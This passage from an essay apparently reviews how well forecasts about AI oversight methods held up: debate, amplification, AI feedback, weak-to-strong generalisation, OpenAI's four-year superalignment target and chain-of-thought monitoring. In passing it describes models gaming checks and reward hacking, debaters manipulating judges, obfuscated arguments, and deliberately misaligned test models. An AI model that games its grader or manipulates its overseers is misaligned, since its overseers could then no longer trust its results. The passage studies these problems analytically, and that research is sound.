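The forecasts that came true were mostly about a limit or a next step that researchers could test within a few years. Yudkowsky's successful forecast used the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily check that the program solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky expected a team that ignored this second problem to move faster than one that tried to solve it, and thought that such difficulties could well add two years to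 the development of a safe system. Developers later worked like the less careful team, and they now spend a good deal of effort on models that pass the check in unintended ways.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's text, Christiano questioned whether a supervisor would ever have to oversee a system far more capable than itself. He argued that people will have a fairly capable AI before they have an extremely capable one, and that it can help to train the next. Even if amplification failed, he expected the overseer to be only a little less capable than the system in training. Developers now use AI graders in roughly this way. His forecast also covers future systems, so only part of it has come true.

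Irving and Askell were right that this research didn't have to wait for better AI. In OpenAI's announcement of their paper, they said that the company was starting the research and hiring social scientists to do it. Within two years, tests using ordinary-language arguments about physics exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which could not have appeared in the earlier game about pixels. Interest in such experiments then faded, and Irving was still trying to get more of them started years later.

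*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests that debate may need judges above some threshold of ability, but describes this as only an intuition. A biased judge who changes his mind when somebody points out the bias would make honesty the winning strategy. If the judge enjoys hearing his bias confirmed, debaters would learn to confirm it. This guess is harder to assess. Later work by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a judge model needs some minimum ability, and in experiments by Carro and colleagues some AI judges became less accurate after a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates what a debater argues from how it argues. Its instructions to the debating model fix the evidence, the accusation and the conclusion, and a separate plan sets how the speaker connects them. If a judge's verdict changes with the plan, something other than the evidence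 has changed it. Testing the threshold itself would require measuring how well many people judge and checking whether debate starts to help above a certain point.

The most instructive failure is in the 2018 debate paper, because Irving and colleagues forecast carefully. They listed ten reasons to worry about debate, and several anticipated later results. One was that an AI might manipulate its judge. They suggested keeping statements short, so that manipulation would take many statements and the opponent could point it out. Eight years later, Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic's word count for a related reason. Another worry was that a dishonest debater could exploit chance, a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly solved in 2023.

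Obfuscated arguments are not among the ten. The closest the paper comes is an example about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Irving and colleagues ask whether a judge who doesn't know the mathematics could follow the dispute over that lemma, but they assume that the debater can find the mistake. The dam example depends on the same assumption, since the opposing system knows to point the engineer to page 212. Barnes and Christiano later found arguments in which neither side knew where the mistake was. Those arguments refuted the general claim about lying, although it may still hold for the many arguments that can withstand a few mistakes.

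The sceptics have fewer failures in the table, but that is partly because their main claims are about systems nobody has built. Yudkowsky listed three possible fates for amplification, and one of them, "never get started", seems to be what happened. He expected this because the method would need too much computing power and too many samples of human behaviour, but researchers seem to have stopped mainly because simpler methods did well on the tasks they had. Christiano had invited such objections through *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest for the best criticisms of amplification. It awarded $5,000 for a discussion by Wei Dai of how hard it would be for an AI to learn corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, in small pieces. That criticism, too, will remain unresolved until someone trains an AI in this way.

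In 2021, Cotra was unsure whether one clean method could work at every level of capability, but she thought that practice on existing models would help researchers find it if it existed. Yudkowsky replied that such a method was not possible, at least "not for us". The five years since have not shown which forecast was better. Cotra's design gave researchers a way to run experiments, but nobody has found the method. Yudkowsky would expect that, but so would anyone who thinks the problem is hard and will take more than five years.

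### OpenAI's four-year target

The 2023 target is the only forecast in the table with a deadline. OpenAI said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that it aimed "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Besides building its automated alignment researcher, the team planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them.

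People immediately disagreed about what the target was. One commenter on the announcement reported hearing from someone inside OpenAI that the four years referred only to building the automated researcher, which would be a much smaller achievement because the researcher would still have to solve alignment. Another argued that safely directing a very capable system to solve alignment is as hard as alignment itself. Someone replied that it is easier, provided that checking a proposed solution is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues had made the same assumption about ordinary tasks in 2018, but nobody has tested it on alignment proposals for superhuman systems.

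OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and Leike went to Anthropic. The target counts as failed under the scoring rule because the group that was going to meet it no longer exists. This is very little evidence about whether the team's methods would have worked, since the team had only begun to publish on weak-to-strong generalisation and OpenAI's work on critics was just appearing.

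Part of the aim remained after the team ended. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Leike on the "much easier" challenge of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. The article, from early 2026, places the automation of the time on the lowest of four levels defined by Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, in which programs written by people automate parts of many tasks. Anthropic's agents have since gone further, inventing and testing their own training methods, though only on problems that came with a score. Somebody could conceivably meet the smaller version of the target by July 2027. Meeting the larger version would also require showing that the solution holds for systems more capable than any that exist.

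### Four possible signs

Some visible feature of an idea might have predicted its success better than anyone's opinion did. Four plausible features are whether the idea worked with the models of its day, fitted existing training, had an easy measure of progress, and had a theoretical guarantee. Success here means that a developer used the method to train or oversee a released model, because adoption is the only kind of success with enough cases to test these features.

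An early demonstration is a poor guide to whether a method will be useful later. AI feedback worked with the models of 2022 and spread quickly. A trial two or three years earlier would probably have failed, since Mu and colleagues found that small models were unreliable graders, and anyone judging by that trial would have rejected the method. GPT-4's debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* showed no clear benefit, but debate slowed reward hacking in a 2026 training run. OpenAI's method of summarizing sections of a book and then summarizing those summaries worked in 2021, but became unnecessary once models could read a whole book.

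Fit with existing training is a better predictor of which ideas worked. Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards each changed only part of the RLHF procedure. In 2018, Christiano wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a safety method. Two of the four criteria in Hubinger's comparison were also about competitiveness, one for the cost of training and one for the performance of the finished system. In their work on amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained their model to imitate answers, but they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified judgements, which is closer to what the book project did.

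The best counterexample is RLHF, which most researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 dismissed as impractical. It became the existing training that later methods had to fit into only because safety researchers built it first. Some more recent methods have fit into existing training and still not caught on. Anthropic could put one of its agents' weak-to-strong methods directly into its production system, but it made no significant difference there. Human labels on reasoning steps can train an ordinary reward model, but DeepSeek tried rewarding steps and gave it up. Adding a short critique to AI feedback, as Kenton and colleagues did, also looks like a modest change, but their result is too recent for its absence from released models to mean much.

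An easy measure seems to attract researchers more reliably than it attracts developers. Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to run, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), which is about choosing weak supervisors by what their students inherit from them, cites at least seven earlier papers that extend or explain the effect. No developer has reported using the method on a released model. Reading tests with answer keys similarly led to many papers on debate, while obfuscated arguments received little attention, partly because experimenters had no easy way to measure them. Verifiable rewards are the obvious case where an easy measure did predict success, since the measure is also the training signal.

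So far, theoretical guarantees have been a poor guide to which methods reach products. Debate had a theorem from the start and has more theory behind it than any rival, but no company has disclosed using it. Constitutional AI and rubric grading reached products without a theorem. Debate's guarantees have found more interest in government. Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, built their safety case around debate, and Holland and colleagues worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute with government funding. These are only two cases, but it makes sense that a body that must decide whether a system is safe would care more about a guarantee than a company that must train the system soon would.

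### Methods that were not on the list

A forecaster in 2018 could not have used the four signs to identify chain-of-thought monitoring without first predicting reasoning models. Once those models existed, monitoring had every sign except a theoretical guarantee.

Verifiable rewards were well known but looked uninteresting. Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by whether their training signal could come from a program, a person, or neither. They called the first kind trivial and gave the design of a transit system as an example of the last. Calling the first kind trivial was fair in a paper about tasks that nobody could score, but reasoning models made much of their progress on those tasks, and that progress changed what needed oversight.

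Two passages in the debate paper come close to this. In one, Irving and colleagues warn that developers may be able to train complex behaviour in simulated environments with little connection to human goals, and that debate could struggle to compete because asking people is slow. In the other, they call it plausible that a strong enough model would argue against its own conclusions internally without being trained to. Reasoning models do now question and revise their own steps before answering. Both passages are worded too weakly to count as forecasts under the rule, and both are side remarks on whether debate would make a system weaker. Neither led anyone to expect that solving problems with known answers would teach models to check themselves.

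### How much weight the scores can bear

Twelve forecasts are a small sample, and they are not independent. Nine involve Christiano, Irving or Yudkowsky, who had been answering one another for years. People who expected nothing from the field rarely wrote that down, and companies keep their internal forecasts private.

Hindsight also affected which forecasts are in the table. The 2020 post on obfuscated arguments is included because the problem turned out to matter, while posts about problems that proved unimportant are harder to find and easier to leave out. A fairer method would score every prediction in a few early documents, including the dull ones, and could start with the ten worries listed in the debate paper.

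The scores also can't measure calibration, because none of the 12 forecasts includes a probability. "Likely" in the amplification paper could mean 55% or 90%, and being wrong at 55% is a much smaller mistake than being wrong at 90%.

Defining success as adoption makes fit with existing training look like a strong sign almost by definition, because developers adopt what is easy to adopt. It also counts a grader that cheaply copies ordinary raters as a success, and a protocol that could catch errors no expert would find as a failure if no company uses it. If success instead meant reliable feedback on work that no expert can check, it would be unclear whether any method had succeeded, except perhaps the checking of formal proofs, so there would be nothing to test the signs against.
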